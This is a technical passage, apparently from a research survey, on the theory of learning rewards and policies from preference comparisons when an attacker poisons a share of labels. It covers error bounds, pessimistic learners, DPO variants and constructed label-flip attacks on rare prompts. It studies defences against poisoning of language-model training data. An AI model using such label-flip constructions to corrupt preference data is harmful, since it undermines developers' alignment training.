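Nika and colleagues extend the guarantee to games with n agents. Each comparison has n labels, one for each agent's preference between the two trajectories, and an attacker who poisons a comparison can falsify all of them. The aim is a joint policy with a small Nash gap, which is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

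The method fits a separate reward for each agent by trimmed maximum likelihood. It then draws a ball around each estimate with a radius of roughly ε/ξ_R, where ξ_R measures how well the feature differences cover the space. For every joint policy, it computes the highest value each agent could get by deviating and the lowest value the agent could get by staying, across all rewards in the agent's ball. The difference between these two values, summed over agents, is with high probability at least as large as the true Nash gap. The method returns the joint policy with the smallest sum.

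With enough data, and again assuming ξ_R ≥ 5ε, the Nash gap is at most of the order of

Hn · [exp(H + √log(n/(2δε)))/ξ_R + (H√d + γ)/ξ_P] · ε,

where ξ_P measures the coverage of the visited features and γ the noise in the rewards. The dependence on ε is the same as for a single agent. The factor n is natural because the Nash gap is a sum over agents. The exponential factor is more severe than before, since exp(H) is already about 22,000 for ten steps.

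Nika and colleagues note that this nearly linear dependence on ε is known to be optimal for one agent and for two agents with opposed interests. However, their algorithm is impractical because it evaluates every joint policy. With two agents, two actions each and ten situations, there are about a million deterministic joint policies. Even these are not always enough, because in some games every equilibrium requires the agents to randomise.

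## Policy guarantees when only the target policy is covered

Every bound under uniform coverage divides by ξ, so the bounds become infinite if the data provide no evidence in even one direction. Trimmed maximum likelihood still returns an estimate, but it can be far from the truth. For example, if the detail-and-politeness dataset lacks its tenth comparison, the labels depend only on the sum of the two weights. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and an attacker poisons 1% of the labels, the best-fitting sum is 0.95, so weights of (0.98, −0.03) fit as well as (0.475, 0.475).

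This matters once the learner has to choose a policy. Suppose one response is a unit more detailed and a unit more polite than a reference response, and a second is a unit more detailed but a unit less polite. Their true rewards relative to the reference are 1 and 0, but the fitted weights (0.98, −0.03) give them rewards of 0.95 and 1.01. A learner that maximises the fitted reward therefore picks the second response and loses 1 unit of true reward, even though the data cover the first response well.

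### A set of rewards instead of one estimate

The likelihood stays under control even without coverage. Mandal and colleagues prove that the fitted weights θ̂ cannot explain the comparisons much better than the true weights θ* do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average log-likelihood of θ̂ exceeds that of θ* by at most

6εH√d + c · (d/N) · log(HN/δ),

where c is a constant. The second term is sampling error. The first covers the poisoning, and it relies only on bounded rewards. Under the paper's caps on weights and features, reward differences are at most of order H√d, and a single comparison cannot favour one candidate reward over another by more than that order. Altering a share ε of the comparisons therefore moves the average by at most order εH√d, whatever features the attacker inserts.

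The learner then keeps every candidate θ whose average log-likelihood is at most ζ below that of θ̂, where ζ is the bound above. With high probability this confidence set contains the true weights. The set can also be centred on the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate, for which the paper's appendix proves the same kind of bound with a 2 in place of the 6. The other 4 accounts only for the comparisons that trimming discards and for its approximate stopping point.

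ζ depends heavily on the caps. For one step and 4,096 features, H√d is 64, so ζ is 3.84 at ε = 1%. A reward that gives every comparison even odds is only 0.69 below a perfect fit, so a set with ζ = 3.84 excludes almost nothing. If weights and features both have length at most 1, the same formula gives ζ = 0.06.

Even then the set is wide. In the detail-and-politeness example with plenty of data, it contains every pair of weights whose sum is between about 0.2 and 1.4, the largest sum the cap allows, although the attack moved the sum by only 0.05. The set is so much wider because the likelihood is flat near its peak. Moving a distance Δ from the best fit lowers the likelihood by an amount proportional to Δ², so a slack proportional to ε allows errors proportional to √ε. At ε = 0.01%, the set would extend about 0.08 to either side, while the attack could move the estimate by 0.0005.

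### Why pessimism over the set protects the learner

The pessimistic learner scores each policy by its worst-case margin, which is its smallest margin over a reference policy under any reward in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest score. It subtracts the reference policy's reward because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. In the example, the worst-case margin is about 0.2 for the detailed and polite response and about −1.4 for the detailed but ruder one, since the set includes rewards that weight politeness far more than detail. The learner therefore picks the right response without knowing how judges weigh detail against politeness.

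The general argument has five steps:

1. The true weights are in the set, so the learned policy's true margin is at least its worst-case margin.
2. The learner chose this policy for its worst-case margin, which is therefore at least as high as the target policy's. Some reward θ† in the set attains the target's worst case.
3. The suboptimality gap is thus at most the target's margin under θ* minus its margin under θ†. This depends on θ* − θ† only in directions where the target differs from the reference.
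4. By the definition of α, the result is at most √α times the root-mean-square error of θ† on the comparisons in the data.
5. Because θ† explains the labels nearly as well as θ*, its predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, with a mean squared difference of order ζ. Dividing by κ, the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, converts this into an error in reward.

If the learner can solve the pessimistic problem exactly, its gap is at most

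(c/κ) · √α · (√(εH) · d^(1/4) + √((d/N) · log(HdN/δ))).

The directions that the learned policy uses have dropped out, so the data no longer have to cover every direction.

### Pessimism in the planner

When the learner does not know how actions lead to new situations, it also has to plan from poisoned trajectories. Zhang and colleagues had already solved this part for data with recorded rewards. Their value iteration subtracts a pessimism bonus from the estimated value of each action. Leaving out sampling error and constants, the bonus is

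H√ε · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where φ is the action's feature vector and Λ is the covariance of the visited features with a small multiple of the identity added. The bonus is large for features that the data rarely contain.

If each option has its own feature and makes up a share p of the data, the one-step bonus is √(ε/p). With ε = 1% and p = 4%, the bonus is 0.5, but the attacker can shift the option's average reward by only 0.25. A bonus from earlier work on learning by exploration equals ε/p here, which in this example is exactly the shift the attacker can cause. When p is below ε, however, that bonus is larger than the square-root one. With ε still at 1% and p = 0.25%, it is 4 and the square-root bonus is 2. Both exceed 1, the largest possible error for rewards between 0 and 1.

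Zhang and colleagues compared the older bonus with the square-root bonus in a simulation with three features, a million data points and ε = 1%. The older bonus stayed close to the greatest possible damage while the data covered all three directions, but it grew rapidly as the smallest eigenvalue shrank. The square-root bonus stayed bounded.

The square root has the same origin as in the likelihood argument. Without uniform coverage, the robust regression inside the planner controls only the mean squared prediction error, which is of order ε. With enough data, the resulting gap is of order

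H²d√(αε)

when the rewards contain no noise and α compares the target's visited features with those in the data. The bound holds for every target policy with a finite α, so the learner competes with the best policy that the data cover, and nobody has to name that policy beforehand. However, the bonus contains ε, so the learner must know ε or a close upper bound on it.

### Searching with a planner that returns only values

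Pessimism over rewards involves two nested problems, finding the best policy and finding the reward that is worst for it. A policy's value is linear in the reward weights θ and in how often the policy visits each situation and action, so the order of the two problems can be swapped without changing the optimal value. Mandal and colleagues therefore search for the reward under which the best policy has the smallest margin. The best policy's value, V*(θ), is convex in θ because it is a maximum of linear functions, and the confidence set is also convex, so a learner can search for this reward by descent.

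To do so it needs the slope of V*. Zhang and colleagues' planner returns a policy and an estimate of its value, but no slope. Mandal and colleagues estimate one by random perturbation:

1. Draw a random vector u and run the planner for the rewards θ and θ + μu, where μ is a small number.
2. Subtract the change in the reference policy's reward from the change in value, divide by μ, and multiply by u.
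3. Average the results over many draws of u.
4. Take a step in the opposite direction and, if that leaves the confidence set, move back to its nearest point.
5. After many steps, average the visited values of θ and run the planner once more for this average reward.

If the planner's values are off by at most f(ε), the bound on the gap becomes

f(ε) + 8(Hd)^(1/4) · √f(ε) + the pessimism bound above.

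For Zhang and colleagues' planner, f(ε) is of order √ε, so the term in the bound containing √f(ε) is of order ε^(1/4) and dominates for small ε. With its other factors, this term is H^(5/4) · d^(3/4) · (αε)^(1/4).

The search error shrinks more slowly with ε than the planner error does, because the search divides by μ. If two values can each be wrong by f, the slope between them can be wrong by about 2f/μ. A larger μ reduces this error but blurs the function over a wider region, which adds an error proportional to μ. The best compromise is a μ of order √f, which makes the total error of order √f too. With ε = 1%, a planner error of 0.1 becomes a search error of about 0.3. Drawing more vectors u does not help, because poisoning biases the planner's values and averaging removes only random errors.

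An exhaustive search would avoid this loss. A learner that queried the planner at every candidate reward and took the lowest reported value would be within 2f of the true minimum. The extra square root therefore comes from using a more efficient algorithm, though even that algorithm needs many planner runs. The paper puts the number at order H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³, which is about 100 billion runs for one step, ten features and ε = 1%, and about 10²⁴ for 4,096 features. This count is based on a higher accuracy than the planner can deliver. With a planner error of order √ε, the paper's convergence theorem gives a dependence of ε^(−3/2) instead of ε^(−3).

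The theorem also assumes that the planner's values are accurate for every candidate reward in the search. Zhang and colleagues guarantee this only relative to policies that the data cover, and the best policy for a wrong candidate reward may lead to situations missing from the data. Nika and colleagues identify this as the main difficulty in their setting, where they assume coverage only for the true reward. Taken strictly, the ε^(1/4) guarantee requires the data to cover the best policy for each candidate reward, which is a stronger condition than covering the target policy.

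### Reading the slope off the policy

If a function is a maximum of linear functions, its slope at θ is the slope of whichever linear function is highest there. Here that slope is the average feature vector of the best policy for θ. If this policy's responses have an average politeness of 0.3, raising the weight on politeness by 0.1 raises the policy's value by 0.03. Perturbation would be unnecessary if the planner returned its policy's average features.

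Mandal and colleagues build such a planner, assuming ν is bounded, by extending Gabbianelli and colleagues' primal-dual method to poisoned data. They write planning as a linear program whose unknowns are how often the policy visits each situation and action at each step. The constraints require each step's visits to follow from those at the step before. The reward at step h is λ_h·θ_h, where λ_h is the policy's average feature vector at that step.

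There may be infinitely many situations, so the algorithm doesn't store the visit frequencies. It updates only two lists of d numbers per step, w_h and β_h. It uses w_h to predict future reward and to define the policy, which chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of a multiple of φ·w_h. It uses β_h to represent the average features through λ_h = Λ_hβ_h, where Λ_h is the covariance of the visited features. The algorithm alternates between changing w to lower the program's Lagrangian (the objective plus penalties for violated constraints) and changing β to raise it.

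Writing λ_h in terms of β_h turns both gradients into averages over the data, which the algorithm estimates using a robust mean estimator. At the end, it multiplies a robust estimate of Λ_h by the average β_h to get the slope used in the search over rewards.

The robust means have errors of order √ε, because the proof bounds only the variance of the quantities it averages, and removing an ε share of such data can shift their mean by that much. But these errors now enter the slope directly, without a division by μ. The final gap is of order

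ν · H² · d^(3/2) · √ε,

and the search needs only about 1/(εν) planner runs, or 100 for ν = 1 and ε = 1%. With one step, α = ν = 1 and all constants equal to 1, this bound is the square of the ε^(1/4) term, so it is the smaller of the two whenever they are below 1.

ν is often much larger than 1, however. If the data cover all directions evenly, each eigenvalue of S is at most 4/d, and a target whose average feature vector has length 1 has a ν of at least d²/16. For 4,096 features that is about a million. The proof is also wasteful here, since it caps the length of β at ν although the definition of ν bounds the square of that length. The theorem requires at least the order of H²d⁴ν⁴/ε² comparisons, which is 100 million for one step, ten features, ν = 1 and ε = 1%.

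### The last step needs a repair

Both algorithms finish by planning for the average reward found in the search, and this can fail. Suppose a response has a single feature that can be −1, 0 or 1, and it is 0 in every recorded response. The labels give no information about the feature's weight θ, so the set contains all weights from −1 to 1, and the pessimistic choice is a response with feature 0. The highest available reward is |θ|, so the search ends near θ = 0. If it ends at 0.001, an exact planner picks the response with feature 1. If the true weight is −1, the learner earns 1 less reward than a target policy that the data cover perfectly.

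The proof misses this case because it bounds the difference between two policies' worst-case values by the smallest difference between their values over the set, but only the largest difference is a valid bound.

A standard fix is to return a policy drawn at random from those the planner found during the search. In the example, θ alternates around zero, so the draw yields 1 and −1 about equally often and earns zero on average, whatever the true weight. With the primal-dual planner, this fix keeps the √ε rate in expectation. It also removes the extra coverage requirement, because the planner then only has to do as well as the target policy under each candidate reward.

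### More coverage or a better algorithm?

The improvement from ε^(1/4) to √ε does not seem to require the new coverage assumption, a bounded ν, in itself. Mandal and colleagues' theorem for the search with exact slope information assumes a finite α and a planner that returns approximate slopes, and it does not involve ν. They use the bounded ν only to construct that planner, so a finite α alone would give √ε if there were another way to estimate a policy's average features from poisoned trajectories.

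For a language model that answers a single prompt, the developer can sample responses from the current policy and average their features. Planning then adds no error from poisoning, just as under uniform coverage, and the gap reduces to the pessimism bound, of order √(αε)/κ. With linear rewards and fixed features, the choice between the two coverage assumptions no longer matters.

This bound can be more useful than the one for uniform coverage, despite its worse power of ε. If weights and features have length at most 1, κ is about 0.1 and no policy can lose more than 2, so a bound above 2 is uninformative. With constants set to 1 and α = 1, the poisoning term stays below 2 for poisoned shares up to about 4%, for any number of features. For the most favourable version of the uniform-coverage bound, the limit was only 0.013% with 4,096 features. Unlike 1/ξ, α can stay near 1 as features are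 added, if the comparisons vary in the same ways as the target policy.

Two things limit this advantage. The tolerable share falls in proportion to 1/α, to about 0.04% when α = 100. With 4,096 features, the sampling term falls below 1 only after roughly ten million comparisons. Still, a developer who knows roughly how the finished model should behave may gain more from comparisons that test those behaviours than from trying to cover every direction.

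### Replacing DPO's loss

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) achieves a √ε guarantee without using a reward model or a confidence set, and without assuming linear rewards. It builds on χPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that represents the reward by π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) instead of log(π/π_ref) alone. The added π/π_ref term grows quickly when the policy makes a response much more likely than the reference model does, so a moderate increase in probability already accounts for a large reward. This keeps the policy close to responses in the data and has the effect of pessimism.

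Square χPO also replaces the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The loss on a false label is then at most 1, while the logarithmic loss has no upper limit unless the method caps the rewards. If the model is 95% sure of a preference and the label contradicts it, the gradient with respect to the reward difference has size 0.95 under the logarithmic loss and 0.09 under the squared loss, so the false label has less influence on the model. Honest labels on that comparison lose influence by the same factor, so the method in effect relies more on close comparisons.

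The measure of coverage is C, the average of π(y|s)/π_ref(y|s) over the target policy's own responses, where π is the target. For any target with a finite C, the gap is at most of the order of

e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C · (√(log(|Π|/δ)/N) + √ε).

R is the largest possible reward, V is a cap on the reward differences that policies in the class can represent, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The class may consist of neural networks, as long as it contains the best policy for the regularised objective and training finds the minimum of the loss. Zhou and colleagues also extend the √ε rate to preferences that no reward can represent, such as a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but this requires coverage of more than a single target policy.

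C can be very large for long texts. If the target policy is on average 10% more likely than the reference model to choose each of its tokens, then over 100 tokens C is about 14,000 and √C is about 117. The exponential factor grows with R just as exp(2L) did with L.

The attacker is also weaker than the one Mandal and colleagues consider. It corrupts labels at random, as in Huber's model, and leaves the responses intact, so it cannot concentrate all the corruption on one thinly covered direction. The algorithm does not take ε as an input, but the theorem guarantees only that a suitable regularisation strength β exists. The best β balances pessimism against estimation error, so it probably depends on ε.

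### Several agents

For games, Nika and colleagues obtain a gap of order √ε under unilateral coverage, where the data cover an equilibrium and every departure from it by a single agent. They build a likelihood-based confidence set for each agent's reward, then search these sets for the rewards that maximize the equilibrium's Nash gap. They take this approach because they know of no theory for primal-dual methods in these games. In place of the Nash gap's gradient, they use a robust estimate of the difference in average features between the two policies that generated the data.

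This substitute is the same at every step, so the search moves in one fixed direction until it reaches the edge of the set. Nika and colleagues justify the substitute by noting that the data cover the equilibrium and deviations from it. But coverage does not make the average features equal, so the guarantee depends heavily on how good the substitute is.

With enough data and search steps, the gap is at most of the order of

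n · H^(5/2) · d^(3/4) · √ε · (1/√C_R + 1/√C_P),

where C_R and C_P measure unilateral coverage of the feature differences and of the visited features. For a Nash equilibrium, the algorithm still has to evaluate every joint policy, which is intractable.

A second version requires only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. At each step of the game, the agents use a procedure called Optimistic Hedge to repeatedly shift probability towards actions that have done well. After T₂ rounds, the procedure adds only about Hn²/T₂ to the gap. The running time is quasi-polynomial in the number of comparisons and features, so it grows faster than any fixed power but much more slowly than an exponential.

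The table lists the guarantees under partial coverage with the requirements stated in their theorems.

| Method | Assumption | Rate in ε | Running cost | Known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration with a bonus, recorded rewards | Finite α for visited features | √ε | One robust regression per step | ε or a close upper bound |
| Reward search with values only | Finite α for differences and visited features | ε^(1/4) | About H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ planner runs | ε |
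| Reward search with a primal-dual planner | Finite α for differences, bounded ν | √ε | About 1/(εν) planner runs, each polynomial in H and d | ε and a bound on ν |
| Square χPO, false labels only | Finite C | √ε | One training run, if it finds the minimum | R and a suitable β |
| Several agents, Nash equilibrium | Unilateral coverage | √ε | Intractable | ε |
| Several agents, coarse correlated equilibrium | Unilateral coverage | √ε | Quasi-polynomial | ε |

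## Whether the square-root loss under partial coverage is unavoidable

The best upper and lower bounds both grow roughly in proportion to ε under uniform coverage. Under partial coverage, the best upper bounds grow as √ε, but the only proven lower bound is linear, of order dHε. Nika and colleagues note that √ε also appears in the known results for single-agent learning and two-player games, and they leave open whether weaker coverage forces a larger loss. No later paper seems to have settled the question.

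A short calculation partly settles whether the square-root loss is unavoidable. A bound on the generalized coverage ratio ν guarantees a linear rate, at least in one-step problems with unlimited computing time, but a bound on the relative condition number α does not guarantee one for any method, however much computing time it uses.

### How the square root enters

A policy's loss depends on the average error in the reward over the responses that the target policy uses. Without full coverage, robust regression limits only the average squared error over the data, to order ε. If Δ is the error in the weights, Zhang and colleagues' proof continues with

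average of |x·Δ| over the target ≤ √(average of (x·Δ)² over the target) ≤ √(α · average of (x·Δ)² over the data),

which is of order √(αε). The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second is the definition of α.

Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the average error by the root-mean-square error, which can be much larger. If the fitted reward is wrong by 1 on 1% of the target's responses and right on the rest, the average error is 0.01 but the root-mean-square error is 0.1. If it is wrong by 0.1 on every response, both are 0.1. An attacker with 1% of the labels can easily cause the first pattern. The square-root loss is unavoidable only if the attacker can also cause a pattern like the second.

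An attacker cannot force a square-root loss when each kind of comparison has its own weight. Suppose kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the data and qᵢ of the target's comparisons with the reference policy, so that α is the largest ratio qᵢ/pᵢ. The learner keeps every set of weights that could have produced the observed win rates if an attacker altered at most a share ε of the labels. Any two of these sets predict win rates that differ by at most 2ε on average over the data, and so by at most 2αε on average over the target. Dividing by κ, the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, converts this into a bound on the difference in reward, so pessimism guarantees a gap of at most 2αε/κ plus sampling error. Because this bound is linear in ε, a square-root loss can arise only when different kinds of comparison share features.

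The policy loss scales with the square root of the regression's squared error, so any extra error in the regression also increases the loss. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, study recorded rewards that depend on only a few of many features. When the data cover a single good policy, their slow regression method has a squared error of order ε, which gives a policy loss of order √ε. Their polynomial-time regression has a squared error of order √ε, which gives a loss of order ε^(1/4). Even with the faster regression, the full algorithm must solve a subproblem that limits the number of nonzero weights, and they know of no polynomial-time method for solving it.

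### Is the pessimism bonus to blame?

Zhang and colleagues wrote that a better dependence on ε would probably need a tighter bonus than their square-root one. They based this on the simulation described earlier, which compared their bonus with an older one, Hε√(φᵀΛ⁻²φ).

They drew the three features from a truncated Gaussian whose covariance had eigenvalues 1, 1 and λ_min, and then progressively reduced λ_min. For 1,000 test points from the same distribution, they calculated how far an attacker could shift the prediction by changing only the targets of 1% of the million data points, each by at most 2. Neither bonus was tight at every level of coverage. Theirs was too loose when coverage was good, and the older one grew sharply as coverage worsened and would level off only at about 10,000 at these settings.

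The slack exists for these data, but they are a favourable case. The third direction is thin because every data point varies a little in it, rather than because a few points vary a lot. Rescaling that direction gives an ordinary Gaussian again, so the attacker gains almost nothing from its thinness. For Gaussian features, the known regression methods have a prediction error of order ε log(1/ε) instead of √ε. The argument with α then gives a policy loss of order √α·ε log(1/ε), which is nearly linear in ε.

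A harder test would use data in which a few comparisons carry all the evidence about some direction.

### A dataset on which every method loses √ε

None of these papers constructs such a dataset for this purpose, but one feature is enough.

1. In a share ε of the prompts, the rare ones, the two recorded responses have features 1 and 0, so x = 1.
2. In all other prompts, both recorded responses have feature 0, so x = 0 and the labels are coin tosses. A policy could also choose responses with features √ε and −√ε there, but the dataset contains none.
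3. The true weight is either 1 or −1.
4. In the rare prompts, honest judges prefer the response with feature 1 at a rate of 73.1% if the weight is 1 and 26.9% if it is −1. The attacker flips enough labels to bring the rate to 50%. This takes 23.1% of the rare labels, well within the budget even if the rare prompts turn up more often than expected.

Every label in the dataset is now a coin toss whichever weight is the true one, so no method can tell the two cases apart. If the weight is 1, the best policy chooses √ε in ordinary prompts and 1 in rare ones. If it is −1, the best policy chooses −√ε and 0. Let m and r be the average features that the learner chooses in ordinary and rare prompts. Its loss is

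The value is (1 − ε)(√ε − m) + ε(1 − r) if the weight is 1, and (1 − ε)(√ε + m) + εr if the weight is −1.

The two losses add up to 2(1 − ε)√ε + ε whatever the learner does, so at least one of them is at least (1 − ε)√ε + ε/2. For ε = 1%, this lower bound is 0.104.

The data still cover the target well as measured by α. The average of x² over the data is ε. If the reference policy always gives a response with feature 0, the target's average squared difference from it is at most (1 − ε)ε + ε, which is less than 2ε, so α, the ratio of these averages, is below 2. The same bound holds for every policy the learner could choose, so requiring a bounded ratio for more policies, as unilateral coverage does, would not help.

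The example works because α compares squared features. A policy that uses 0.1 units of a feature in every prompt has the same average square as one that uses a full unit in 1% of prompts, but it changes the average reward ten times as much. This could plausibly happen with a language model. For example, its developer might learn the value of caution from a few prompts where the responses differed sharply, and the model might then become slightly more or less cautious everywhere.

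No guarantee that assumes only a bounded α can therefore be linear in ε for all datasets. In one-step problems, the pessimistic learner of the previous section achieves order √(αε)/κ, so √ε is the optimal power there. Adding a constant feature puts the example's recorded rewards between 0 and 1, and α stays below 3 for small ε. A better bonus therefore cannot remove the square root from Zhang and colleagues' theorem unless the theorem also assumes more about the data.

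### For a fixed dataset the loss becomes linear

In the example, the rare prompts become rarer as the poisoned share ε shrinks. In real data, the share of rare prompts does not depend on ε. Suppose instead that rare prompts always make up 1% of the data and that the unrecorded responses have features 0.1 and −0.1. Then, when ε is small, the attacker can hide the sign of the weight only if the weight is also small.

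| Poisoned share | Largest weight whose sign the attacker can hide | Loss that no method can avoid | √ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (the cap) | 0.104 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.040 | 0.0042 | 0.01 |
| 0.001% | 0.0040 | 0.00042 | 0.0032 |

Below a certain point, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth also cuts the loss to a tenth.

A general bound explains this. Let v be the target's average feature vector minus the reference policy's, and let ν = vᵀΣ⁻²v, defined on feature differences rather than the sums of features that Mandal and colleagues use. The argument applies to one-step problems with plenty of data and an attacker who changes only labels.

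1. As in the table of separate cases, the learner keeps every θ that could have produced the observed labels if an attacker altered at most a share ε of them. The true weights θ* are in this set.
2. Any two members of the set predict win rates that differ by at most 2ε on average over the data. Their rewards therefore differ by at most 2ε/κ on average.
3. The pessimistic policy's gap is at most v·Δ, where Δ = θ* − θ† and θ† is the member of the set that is worst for the target.
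4. Let y = Σ⁻¹v, a vector of length √ν. Then v·Δ = yᵀΣΔ, which is the average of (y·x)(x·Δ) over the data.
5. Feature differences have length at most 2, so |y·x| is at most 2√ν. The gap is therefore at most 2√ν · 2ε/κ = 4√ν·ε/κ.

The proof doesn't use squared error as an intermediate step, so no square root of ε appears. If the attacker can change features too, the learner must also allow for false feature differences, which doubles the bound.

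In the one-feature example, ν is about 1/ε, so the bound is of order √(1/ε)·ε = √ε, which matches the loss found there. A fixed limit on ν rules out the example once ε is small enough. The same holds for the ν based on sums, because at least one response in every recorded pair has feature 0, so the sum and the difference are equal in size.

For any single dataset, a finite α also makes this ν finite. If λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ, then ν ≤ α/λ, and the linear bound is of order √(α/λ)·ε/κ, which is smaller than √(αε)/κ whenever λ is larger than ε. The square-root loss therefore matters only if the data contain some evidence about a direction, but less than about ε. With 4,096 features and some evidence in every direction, λ is below 0.001, so a developer cannot rule out the square-root loss at ε = 1%. At ε = 0.01%, a well-spread dataset could avoid it.

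Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, prove a bound of this linear kind for DPO with log-linear policies. Flipping a label changes that comparison's contribution to the gradient by βx, whatever the current weights are. A developer can therefore work out before training which flips would do the most harm. Their method removes the K pairs with the longest feature differences, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips, and never tries to find the false labels. The weights then stay within a distance of order

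(K/N) / (βcλ)

of those that DPO would have learned from clean labels. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the remaining pairs' covariance on the subspace where training moves the weights, and c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) that can arise during training.

The comparison is with DPO on clean data, not with the best policy, and removing good pairs also causes some error. In the one-feature example, setting K to the number of rare prompts would delete all of them. λ would then be zero and the sign of the weight unknown, so the method would give no protection from the √ε loss.

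### Attackers who cannot choose their labels

The one-feature example also depends on an attacker who can target the rare prompts. Zhou and colleagues study random label corruption for Square χPO, in which every comparison has the same chance ε of a false label. Two rewards that fit the data then predict win rates within 2ε of each other on every recorded pair, not just on average. The average squared error in reward is therefore at most (2ε/κ)², and the argument with α gives a loss of at most 2√α·ε/κ. The √ε loss in their guarantee is thus avoidable under this kind of corruption if rewards are linear and data are plentiful.

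Random corruption also leads to nearly linear rates when the learner chooses its own data. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (2020) studies contextual bandits, in which a learner sees a situation, chooses an action and observes the reward. Under Huber's contamination model, the paper's polynomial-time algorithm has long-run regret per round at most proportional to the contamination rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

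A developer can hold dishonest contractors to roughly this weaker kind of attack by assigning pairs to them at random.

### Fast methods and long horizons

With finite data, the learner in the linear bound can test two candidates θ and θ′ by counting how often the label agrees with the sign of (θ − θ′)·x. Each candidate predicts a share of agreements, and the attacker can move the observed share by at most ε. Sampling error adds order √(d/N) across all such tests. The learner is slow because the number of candidates to compare grows exponentially with the number of features.

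A quicker method works for recorded rewards if the features are intact and each reward can change by at most 1. Ordinary least squares then gives an estimate θ̂ for which Σ(θ̂ − θ*) has length at most ε, apart from sampling error. The learner can keep every θ for which Σ(θ̂ − θ) has length at most ε. These θ form an ellipsoid, and using the worst one for a given policy lowers that policy's estimated value by exactly ε√(vᵀΣ⁻²v), where v is now the policy's average feature vector.

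This penalty has the same form as the older bonus in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, but it is applied to a policy's average features instead of to each action separately. The square-root bonus is valid for the same estimate, so a learner can use whichever is smaller. This gives a linear rate where ν is small and avoids the older bonus's rapid growth where ν is large.

The least-squares argument is harder to extend to preference labels because the Bradley–Terry curve is not straight. Its slope differs from one comparison to the next, which in effect reweights the covariance, and the squared inverse of the reweighted matrix can be much larger than one would expect from ν. If all reward differences are small, the curve is almost straight and the argument applies approximately. It seems to be an open question whether a polynomial-time method can reach a loss of order √ν·ε for preference labels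 in general. The fast algorithm by Mandal and colleagues, which assumes a bounded ν, has a loss of order ν√ε, so there may be room to improve it.

Longer horizons add errors in estimating what follows each action. In a linear decision process, these errors are also linear in the features, so a similar bound with a separate ν for each step looks plausible. A full proof would have to handle finite data and a planner that fits each step to its own estimates of later steps. A linear rate would also require more accurate gradient estimates than the robust averages in Mandal and colleagues' planner, which have error of order √ε.

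### Why the learner must know the poisoned share

All these pessimistic methods need to know ε or an upper bound on it. Zhang and colleagues use a choice between two options to prove that this requirement is unavoidable without full coverage.

Suppose there are 10,000 records. Option A appears in 100 of them and paid 1 every time. Option B appears in the other 9,900 and paid 1 half of the time and otherwise 0. Two histories fit these records equally well:

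- Nobody touched the data. A always pays 1 and is the better option.
- A never pays anything, and an attacker with ε = 1% changed all 100 of its zeros to ones. B is the better option.

A method whose loss goes to zero on clean data as the dataset grows has to choose A here. In the second history it then loses 0.5 per decision, even though B makes up 99% of the data and α for B is about 1.01. In general, if A makes up a share p of the data, the loss is ε/(2p), which is one half when p = ε. The attack does not always succeed, because the number of records of A varies by chance. By the theorem, for any ε up to one half, there is a problem where such a method loses at least 0.5 with probability at least one quarter.

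The same thing happens with comparisons. In the earlier dataset, 100 of 10,000 comparisons test a feature, and 46 flips turn a 73% preference into a 27% one. The same number of flips can also turn 27% into 73%. If a policy can choose between a response with the feature and a reference response without it, a learner that trusts clean data will then add a feature that judges dislike. The right choice is the reference response, which requires no evidence about the feature, so its α is zero.

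A learner with ε set to 1% can choose B in both histories, which loses 0.5 if the data are clean. That loss is within its guarantee, because α for option A is 100 and √(αε) is 1. The setting for ε therefore determines which of the two mistakes the learner risks. Setting ε too high loosens the bounds moderately, since a value four times too large only doubles a loss bound of order √ε.

The conflict is mild when coverage is good. The planner for uniform coverage doesn't need a value of ε, and the loss ε/(2p) is within its guarantee because p is then at least ξ. Zhang and colleagues also note that the argument fails for a learner who can collect new data. Such a learner can try A and B equally often, so an attacker with 1% of the records can shift A's average by only about 0.02. For a developer who cannot estimate ε, buying new comparisons in the poorly covered direction may help more than any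 choice of algorithm.

### Weighting records by their uncertainty

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a linear corruption term, apparently without requiring full coverage. It studies learning from recorded rewards and allows the value function to be nonlinear. However, its measure of corruption and its coverage condition both differ from those used so far.

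They measure the total size of the changes instead of the share of changed records. For record i at step h, let ζᵢʰ be the true expectation of "reward plus value of the next situation" minus its corrupted expectation. The corruption level ζ is the sum of |ζᵢʰ| over all n trajectories and H steps. In a one-step problem, ζ/n = 0.01 whether the attacker changes 1% of the records by 1 or every record by 0.01. The attacker acts during data collection and can change the reward and the next situation, but not the situation and action already recorded.

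Their coverage condition requires a constant C > 0 such that, for any two candidate value functions f and f′ and at every step,

average of (f − f′)² over the data ≥ C · (largest value of |f − f′|)².

Up to logarithmic factors, the suboptimality gap is then at most of order

H√(ln M/(Cn)) + ζ/(Cn),

where M measures the size of the function class. They prove a lower bound of order ζ/(Cn) for linear problems, so the corruption term is close to the best possible. For linear functions, however, they derive the condition from a smallest eigenvalue of order 1/d, which is uniform coverage at nearly the highest level possible. The rate is linear there for the same reason as in the earlier theorems.

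The method itself is useful for seeing where the square root goes. In ordinary regression, the sum of squared errors over the data can grow by order ζ, which makes the average squared error of order ε. Ye and colleagues divide each record's influence by

σᵢ² = max(1, uncertaintyᵢ/a),

where a is a small constant proportional to 1/ζ. In a linear model, the uncertainty of a record is roughly √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), so it is large where few other records point in the same direction. With these weights, the corruption drops out of the leading part of the confidence radius. The weights depend on one another, so the algorithm recomputes them until no σᵢ² more than doubles in a round.

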